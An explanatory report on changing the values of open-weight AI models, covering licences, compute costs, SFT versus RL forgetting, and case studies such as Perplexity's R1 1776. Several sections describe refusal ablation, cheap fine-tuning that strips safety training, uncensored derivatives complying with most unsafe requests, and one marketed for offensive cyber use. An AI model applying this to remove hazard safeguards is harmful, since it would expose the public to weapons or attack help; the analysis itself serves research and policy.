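# Prospects for changing the values of open-weight AI models as they grow more capable

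## What does it take to give an open-weight model different values?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish such models, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself and sells access to the models. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also alter them. They might improve a skill, such as the model's grasp of Portuguese tax law, or change its moral, political or cultural dispositions, such as what it treats as wrong, which authorities it relies on, and how it discusses abortion or Taiwan. Value customization means changing these dispositions.

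A model with open weights does not necessarily come with its training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "fully open" for models that include both, such as the Olmo family from the research institute Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all. Fully open models are rare among well-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models and found none that shipped the full data recipe. Most people who want to change a model's values therefore start with a finished model and can only partly reconstruct how it was trained.

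### How a language model comes by its values

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build it in stages. The longest is usually pretraining, in which they run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, they minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t.

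The base checkpoint is the set of weights saved at the end of pretraining. Given the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?", it may produce a vegan's blog post, a butcher's reply or more exam questions, because each of these follows a question like that somewhere on the web. It can imitate many moral outlooks but expresses none of them consistently, although the outlooks most common in its training text appear most often.

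Post-training turns a pretrained model, which imitates text, into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token objective as pretraining to example conversations, so the model learns to answer in the same manner as the examples. If those answers treat meat-eating as something thoughtful people disagree about, the model will too.

The next stage is preference training, in which people, or other models working from written principles, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) briefly describes two common ways to use these comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the judges' preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the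 reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning (RL) in general means training a model on its own attempts, scored by a reward. A typical version maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage began. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The reward may come from judgements about tone and character. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, much of it comes from automatic checks on mathematics and code, and heavy training of this kind may make a model's dispositions costlier to change afterwards.

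A model's values come from a range of possible behaviors learned in pretraining, and post-training does most of the selecting among them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. The paper also reviews attempts to shape models by filtering the pretraining text. Filtering out entire fields of science or engineering seems to build durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

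That contrast is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's values, because a moral outlook seems more like a propensity than like knowledge of virology. If so, later training should be able to change it. But the experiments concerned toxicity and refusal, and did not test whether training can replace one ethical tradition with another.

### Values, refusals and hazard safeguards

A derivative is a model made by modifying another developer's released weights. People who discuss derivatives often conflate modifications that have little to do with one another.

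Suppose a Catholic school retrains a model on answers based on the catechism. When asked about assisted dying, the original model set out several positions, but the retrained model argues against it. The school has changed the model's values, but it doesn't want the model to be more willing to help fraudsters.

Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, edits a model's weights to disable the internal signal linked to declining requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates such edits, says in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the procedure "turns a model into an answering machine". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared 20 derivatives with weakened or missing safeguards against unmodified models and found that the derivatives complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the originals. Yet much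 of the model's character seems to survive. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, described the "bubbly persona" with which some of these models cheer on violent plans. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with an edit that removes refusals and leaves the eager assistant persona in place. Refusal ablation therefore does little for someone who wants a model with a different character, such as a stern or devout one.

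A hazard safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from helping with serious harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, took down a derivative of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose maker had used the loss of a hazard safeguard as a selling point, marketing the derivative as "abliterated for offensive cyber".

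In practice the categories overlap. Many hazard safeguards are trained refusals, so an edit that removes refusal in general removes them too. Other safeguards depend on what the model was never taught. If the developer kept dangerous biology out of the pretraining text, a model that never refuses can still provide little of it. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before, so the Catholic school might accidentally weaken a safeguard and would do well to test for that.

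### Why people want other values

A developer that serves the whole world has to choose how to answer contested questions, and no choice suits everyone. A seminary may want a tutor that reasons from within its tradition, and a political group may want a model that doesn't treat its position as eccentric. Novelists complain for a different reason, since a model that keeps apologising writes poor villains. Fiction may account for a good part of the existing efforts to modify models, since the search terms behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay" alongside words like "uncensored".

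Others object to the concentration of power. Lambert writes that supporters of open models are motivated partly by worry about trusting one group to govern the technology, and partly by an older ideal of freedom from open-source software. Weidmann complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Someone could share that complaint and still want to keep the safeguards against hazards, though Weidmann himself favours unrestricted models.

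Nations and language communities have gone furthest in taking control of the models they use. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Both groups wanted to avoid depending on terms set elsewhere, but neither retrained someone else's model to change its values, and a speech model has few values to change. Researchers have other reasons for wanting control. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights.

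### The chain of conditions

Wanting a different model is the easy part. For a given community and a given model, all of the following must hold:

- a developer releases the weights;
- the licence permits changes;
- the release includes a checkpoint that is a usable starting point;
- some method shifts the values without wrecking the skills;
- someone has the money and the expertise to apply it;
- someone can host the result and run it.

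A project to change an open-weight model's values fails if any one requirement is unmet. The hardest requirement to meet depends on who is attempting the project. A hobbyist may run out of money long before a licence restricts them, while a government ministry with a large budget may find that nobody has released a model worth retraining.

Developers cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of writing and which no one could have recalled. Stricter conditions on release can therefore reduce the supply of future models, especially the most capable ones, but the models already in circulation will stay available.

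Licences at present seem to leave people fairly free to change an open-weight model's values. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Both licences let people modify and redistribute a model, even commercially, as long as they keep the notice. Some newer models have custom terms. Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from inference services above a $20 million threshold, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. Other licences require branding or forbid certain uses. None of the conditions Lambert lists bans retraining itself, though an acceptable-use policy could forbid some of the purposes people retrain a model for. Courts have tested few of these terms.

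Money and hardware matter more as models grow. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that the largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill about 5.6 terabytes before any retraining starts. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Downloads are concentrated among models that need less hardware. Among models of known size, those above 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads to date, and those below one billion for 83%. These counts include automated and repeated downloads, so they overstate the number of users, but most users are clearly not working with the most capable models.

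If nobody runs a modified model as an online service, only people with suitable machines can use it. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. Nearly all other distribution of uncensored models was through downloads, mostly from one website.

### How large the ecosystem is

凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), citing Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that the platform hosts more than 3 million public models and that people have built over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories added a day. Many derivatives are just compressed or reformatted copies. Most models are also little used, and 85.6% of all models in the summer survey had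 fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

Counts of models with weakened safeguards are much smaller, and they depend on the search terms. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) found about 7,000 in November 2025 by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a far longer list of terms and found 8,608 repositories in October 2025. In May 2026 NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models, against about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. These counts don't show a decline, because each used different search criteria. The clearest sign of a trend is the tenfold rise in abliterated models between 2024 and 2026.

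All of these figures concern refusals. The searches would miss a model retrained to reason like a Calvinist or a Confucian unless its maker used one of the search words, so the number of models that have been given different values is largely guesswork. The counts do show that thousands of modified models can circulate publicly and that the tools for making and sharing them exist.

### How far open models trail closed ones

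Anyone who customizes an open-weight model gives up whatever lead proprietary models have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that lead in days, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first date when a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The supply of the strongest open-weight models therefore depends partly on Chinese developers.

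The lag varies considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 started 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

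These numbers may somewhat understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

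The gap between open-weight models and the leading models also varies by task. On a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn survey, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks, and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the open models scored below 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A religious publisher that wants a capable conversational model would hardly notice a lag of a few months, but a laboratory that wants a research assistant with different values would, for now, have to accept a much less capable one.

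## Why does reinforcement learning make values harder to change?

The open-weight models closest in capability to proprietary ones are reasoning models, which owe much of their skill at mathematics, code and long tasks to reinforcement learning. Someone who retrains such a model to change its values presumably wants to keep that skill, and older chat models had less of it for retraining to damage.

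### One round of training

A common algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes as follows:

1. The developer draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems.
2. The model writes several attempts at each one.
3. A reward function scores every attempt, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the others for the same prompt, which gives the attempt's advantage.
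5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

The changed model then writes the next round of attempts. If attempt i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the attempts at that one prompt. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Had two of the four succeeded, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a lone success on a hard problem counts for more. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has nothing to teach. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so the version in *OR Else*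 (2026) puts a small floor under the standard deviation.)

Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy because the example answers come from people or another model.

### What imitation makes a model forget

Fine-tuning a model on example answers is the cheapest way to give it new values, but this may overwrite abilities it learned through reinforcement learning.

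Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for SFT and the RL method GRPO. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the training task, and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, which included two tests of safety behaviour. A negative drop is a small improvement.

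| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
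| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both groups attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data. RL can only reweight answers that the model already gives with some frequency, so among the many ways to succeed at a task, it tends to settle on one close to the original behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues measured that closeness as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task's prompts. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits and clothing, and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, they could also work out which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The choice of training data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

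In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused substantially broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This supports the idea that, for skills, a model forgets more when the training text is further from what it would write itself. If the same holds for values, teaching a model an outlook far from its own will cause more forgetting than teaching it a similar one. A change of values is meant to move the model away from what it used to say, but the customizer can still avoid needless distance, for instance by keeping the model's usual phrasing and format.

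The case against SFT weakened in November 2026. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the earlier experiments with lower learning rates, which make each step smaller, and smaller batches, which allow more steps over the same data. On the Llama general-knowledge task, where Chen and colleagues had seen the 38.5-point drop, SFT now matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate but found that the model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain part of the difference.

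Gentle settings did not always prevent losses on other tasks. When Joshi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on bar exam questions, the best SFT run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. Most of the losses they saw were on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Multiple-choice scores held up fairly well, so anyone who checks a retrained model only with multiple-choice tests could miss the damage.

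Models also forget during RL. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that during long runs on a fixed set of prompts, models repeatedly forget and relearn how to solve problems they had mastered. When a model solves a problem on every attempt, those attempts have zero advantage, so they don't reinforce the skill while training on other problems changes the weights.

All of these experiments trained skills with checkable answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing re-alignment in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model it was built from scores 40.8%, so a small amount of carelessly prepared data erased the entire gain from reasoning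 training on these tests.

RL cannot have caused s1.1-32B's fragility, however, because the model learned to reason through SFT on worked solutions, as did the other two models in the paper. The fragility seems to come from having a long-reasoning skill at all. The learning rate was also five times the lower one that Chen and colleagues tried, so a lower rate might have done less harm.

### Values inside the reasoning

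A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and its values can show up in both. If the Catholic school that retrained a model on the catechism used examples containing only final answers, the model may still deliberate about assisted dying as it did before, weighing autonomy against suffering. It may then either give a conclusion that doesn't follow from that reasoning or drift back to its old one. If the examples show the model skipping deliberation, it may learn to answer without thinking first.

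Huang and colleagues' results fit the second possibility. The examples that reduced accuracy the most had a short, fixed passage in place of real thinking. When they used examples with long chains of thought instead, average accuracy fell by only 7.1 points, to 56.3%. But the model's behaviour also changed less. It answered 30.8% of harmful questions harmfully, down from 60.4%, whereas the short examples had brought that share down to 0.8%.

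One of the other models, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on a science test after training on the long examples. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related model had written the examples. The share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Longer reasoning is not always clearly better. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. It also cites a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. Refusal is an imperfect measure of values, since a model can decline a request without weighing any moral considerations. But answering from within a moral tradition requires applying that tradition to a case, so someone customizing a model probably needs examples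 that show the reasoning. Those examples take longer to write and are harder for a non-specialist to check.

### Rewarding a value without a checker

Since on-policy training is the more forgiving method, the obvious plan is to use RL for the new values too. Unlike a mathematics problem, though, the question of whether a son should overrule his dying father's wishes has no answer key, so someone has to supply the score, usually through a reward model, as in RLHF, or a judge model with written principles.

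Either substitute can go wrong in ways that an answer key cannot. A judge model has values and may mark down a faithful Calvinist answer as harsh. It may also reward superficial features, so that the model being trained learns to quote scripture more often without reasoning any differently. And if the judge gives every attempt the same score, such as seven out of ten, the advantages are all zero and the model being trained learns nothing.

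Refusals come closer to being checkable. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a reasoning model to think about safety, selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, then applies RL with several verifiable safety rewards. The second stage fits the GRPO formula, because prompts that are too easy or too hard produce no spread in the scores. No similar set of automatic checks exists for whether an answer is properly Confucian.

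*Value Drifts* (2025) gives some direct evidence on values by tracing models' stances on contested topics through post-training. It finds that SFT largely sets these stances. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express much the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed sharply in values, preference training did override the stances set by SFT. So a community doesn't need a set of correct answers if it can produce pairs that differ clearly in values, though it still has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

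RL can also only reinforce answers that the model already produces. Suppose a model gives the desired kind of answer once in a thousand attempts. With 16 attempts per prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. With 128 attempts, the chance is still 12%. A judge that gives partial credit would help, and so would a short round of SFT beforehand to make such answers more common.

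Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT, may avoid much of this. The model answers a prompt in its own words. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is also shown an example answer, then supplies target probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model towards those targets. The data are on-policy, and the method needs only example answers, not a reward function. On the bar exam task it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, a better trade-off than with ordinary SFT. The tasks were chemistry, tool calls and law, so we can only guess whether the method would work for values, but it looks promising.

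### Environments that outsiders lack

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which search the web, run code and edit files over many steps. This training requires an environment for the model to act in and a way to score the outcome. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes RL in "real and synthetic environments", and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean national model, describes scenarios built for coding, office work and conversations that involve tools. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, describes agent training over contexts of up to a million tokens, with software that preserves the state of each unfinished attempt. According to third-party research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions by RL and then distilled them into one model.

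Few outsiders could repeat that, but they may not need to. A religious publisher, for example, can change how a model discusses marriage without a simulated office. Simulated environments matter more for testing, because a questionnaire won't reveal whether value training has made the model worse at a forty-step coding task. They also matter if the values should govern actions, such as whether an agent will deceive a supplier for its user.

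Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot released three pieces of its training infrastructure with the weights, including AgentEnv. Anyone using such a system still has to supply the tasks and ways of scoring them.

### How little RL moves the weights

Some evidence points the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had not changed. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%, after more than 8,000 steps of RL. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter count and found 36% to 92% unchanged for RL and 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. If RL changes so little, the values set before it might be stored much as they were, and further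 training might still change them easily.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the software rounds the result. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. RL typically uses tiny learning rates. At a rate of 0.000002, a standard optimizer would need about forty steps in the same direction to produce a visible change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically but had no sparsity. Even in bfloat16, the share of unchanged weights shrinks as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026).

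So RL makes small changes to most weights, which is still a gentler intervention than SFT, but this doesn't establish whether values become easier to change. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy problem, the size of the weight change was a poor predictor of how much the model forgot, and a small change to the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues' count includes models that went through preference training with DPO, and in the largest of them 95% of the weights stayed the same. That is mildly good news for customizers, since it suggests that later training can also alter a model's preferences with small changes. None of these studies measured how hard it was to change the same values at several points in one model's RL training, which would settle the question.

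### Memory and rent

Larger models cost more to train, whether or not they have been through RL. Conventional full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The table applies this to a 32-billion-parameter model and to Kimi K3, on accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The hourly cost assumes $2.74 per Nvidia H100, the price EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives for completed rentals in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53, which would add 29% to the cost.

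| Job | Memory | Accelerators | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, 32 billion parameters | 512 GB | 7 | $19 |
| Full training, Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB | 560 | $1,534 |
| Holding Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 18 | $49 |

The last row is roughly the minimum memory for training a small add-on while the original weights stay frozen. All three figures leave out the memory used to process text, which grows with the text's length, so a real job needs more. But 16 bytes per parameter is a rule of thumb, and some set-ups need less. Huang and colleagues measured 414 gigabytes for full training of their 32-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

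Their run took ten minutes on eight H200 accelerators. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour per chip in November 2026, and even at that rate the run would cost about $7. A customizer would have to repeat the run to find settings that preserve the model's other skills. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of settings per task for SFT, then showed that a simple search could work with only four. At 32 billion parameters, writing good examples will probably cost far more than the computing for this kind of fine-tuning.

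Full training of Kimi K3, by contrast, would require 560 connected accelerators, which would cost nearly $37,000 a day to rent, assuming the customizer could find them and engineers who know how to run them.

### The price of generated attempts

RL takes compute that SFT on ready-made examples does not, because the model must generate all the attempts it learns from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes reasoning batches of 64 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 1,024 attempts, in a context of up to 64,000 tokens. Its tool-use batches had 16 prompts with 128 attempts each, in a context of up to 128,000 tokens.

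*CloudGPU API Pricing* listed Qwen3.8 27B at $2.70 per million output tokens on 7 November 2026. Rough estimates based on that price are on the high side, because the provider was not the cheapest for any of its models. If each reasoning attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, a batch costs about $28 and a run of 200 batches about $5,500. If the attempts filled the whole context, the run would cost around $35,000. If the model instead gives 500-token answers to moral questions, with the same number of attempts, 200 batches cost less than $300, plus the cost of having the judge read them.

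RL can also take up more memory. Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each attempt is, which GRPO doesn't need. Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the original model to measure how far the new one has drifted. At 2 bytes per parameter, this copy adds 64 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model and 5.6 terabytes for Kimi K3. It seems to be optional, since Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a drift penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that dropping the penalty made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following.

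The computation needed to generate text rises more slowly with model size than memory does, at least for models built like Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Compared with a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights, it needs about four times the computation per token but about a hundred times the memory. A community that wants to change Kimi K3's values would therefore run into the memory requirement first, even if Moonshot had never used reinforcement learning.

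## What can cheap retraining change in a reasoning model?

Most communities that want a reasoning model with different values can't pay for a long RL run, so they will probably try a cheaper method, such as fine-tuning the model on a small set of example answers or using refusal ablation, which edits the weights without example answers. This kind of fine-tuning has been affordable for years. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using technology available in 2024. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen.

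### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, the best-known attempt to change a reasoning model's politics by fine-tuning. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1, which tended to refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or to answer with the Chinese government's position. Its team wrote, in a post quoted by eWeek, that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

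*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China. The team built a classifier to recognise text about those topics in many languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a chain of thought in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity had difficulty getting good answers and did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from, so outsiders can't check whose account of Taiwan or Tiananmen the model learned.

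Perplexity tested the retrained model on about 1,000 sensitive prompts, and people and AI judges rated how evasive or censored each answer was. The original R1 censored around 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none. The rate was about 73% for DeepSeek-V3 and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on three tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics changed by a few tenths of a percent. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop of about a third of one problem. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, concludes that the retraining had no impact on core reasoning.

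The model s1.1-32B lost about half its accuracy after training on 1,000 short refusals. Perplexity got a better outcome with R1, a model twenty times larger, using forty times as many examples that contained full reasoning resembling R1's own. Any of these differences might explain the better outcome, but the last fits best with the evidence that models forget less when the training text is close to what they would write themselves.

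Perplexity ran all of these tests itself, and they measured evasion. A model that answered every question about Taiwan with a crude anti-Beijing slogan could also have scored 0% for censorship. So the results show that R1 1776 stopped avoiding the subjects, which was most of what Perplexity wanted, but they are little evidence of the quality or balance of its new views.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) made the more damaging criticism in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They wrote a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, without using a fixed list, and ran it on the smaller 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. With its weights stored in 16 bits each, the model refused none of the politically sensitive topics in question. When they compressed the weights to 8 bits, it refused ten groups of them. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the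 compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving customers the compressed one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Perhaps the new behaviour depended on weight changes so small that coarser rounding disturbed them. Whatever the cause, the retraining had not fully removed the old behaviour. Many people run community models in compressed form, so a customizer needs to test the exact file that users will download.

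Some developers still train newer models this way. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests involving criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. The gap was 55 points for the larger V4 Pro and under 10 points for ten of the nineteen models tested. But few before-and-after tests of politically retrained 2026 reasoning models have been published, so people still rely on R1 1776 more than they should, given that its results come from one company's test of its own product.

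### Removing refusals does not install values

Refusal ablation grew out of research into how models work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied the internal activity of chat models, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusal seemed to depend largely on how far that point lay along one particular direction. Suppressing activity along this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding to it made them refuse harmless ones.

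Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, with a shared core and some features that shape the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews research that separates refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. A model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it, which suggests that its moral classifications can persist after it stops refusing.

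Reasoning models can also avoid a subject by skipping their reasoning. Rager and colleagues noticed that when a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused, it nearly always closed its chain of thought before writing anything in it. When they made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so skipping mostly accompanied refusal rather than causing it. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found an internal signal for this skipping in a smaller R1 model. With the signal reversed, the model reasoned about why Tiananmen is a taboo subject and listed the reasons.

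Suppose a user in Taipei installs a Chinese model from which someone has removed the refusals, and hopes that the politics went with them. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested that hope on two recent models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each with and without refusal ablation. Ko showed them pairs of statements, one consistent with the position of Taiwan's government, the Republic of China (ROC), and one with that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). The score for a pair is

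d = P(yes | ROC statement) − P(yes | PRC statement)

A model that agrees with the first statement 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time scores +0.7. One that always takes Beijing's position would score −1. The table shows average scores over 16 pairs of statements about sovereignty, in Traditional characters (used in Taiwan), Simplified characters (used in mainland China), and English.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
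|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, refusals removed | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, refusals removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

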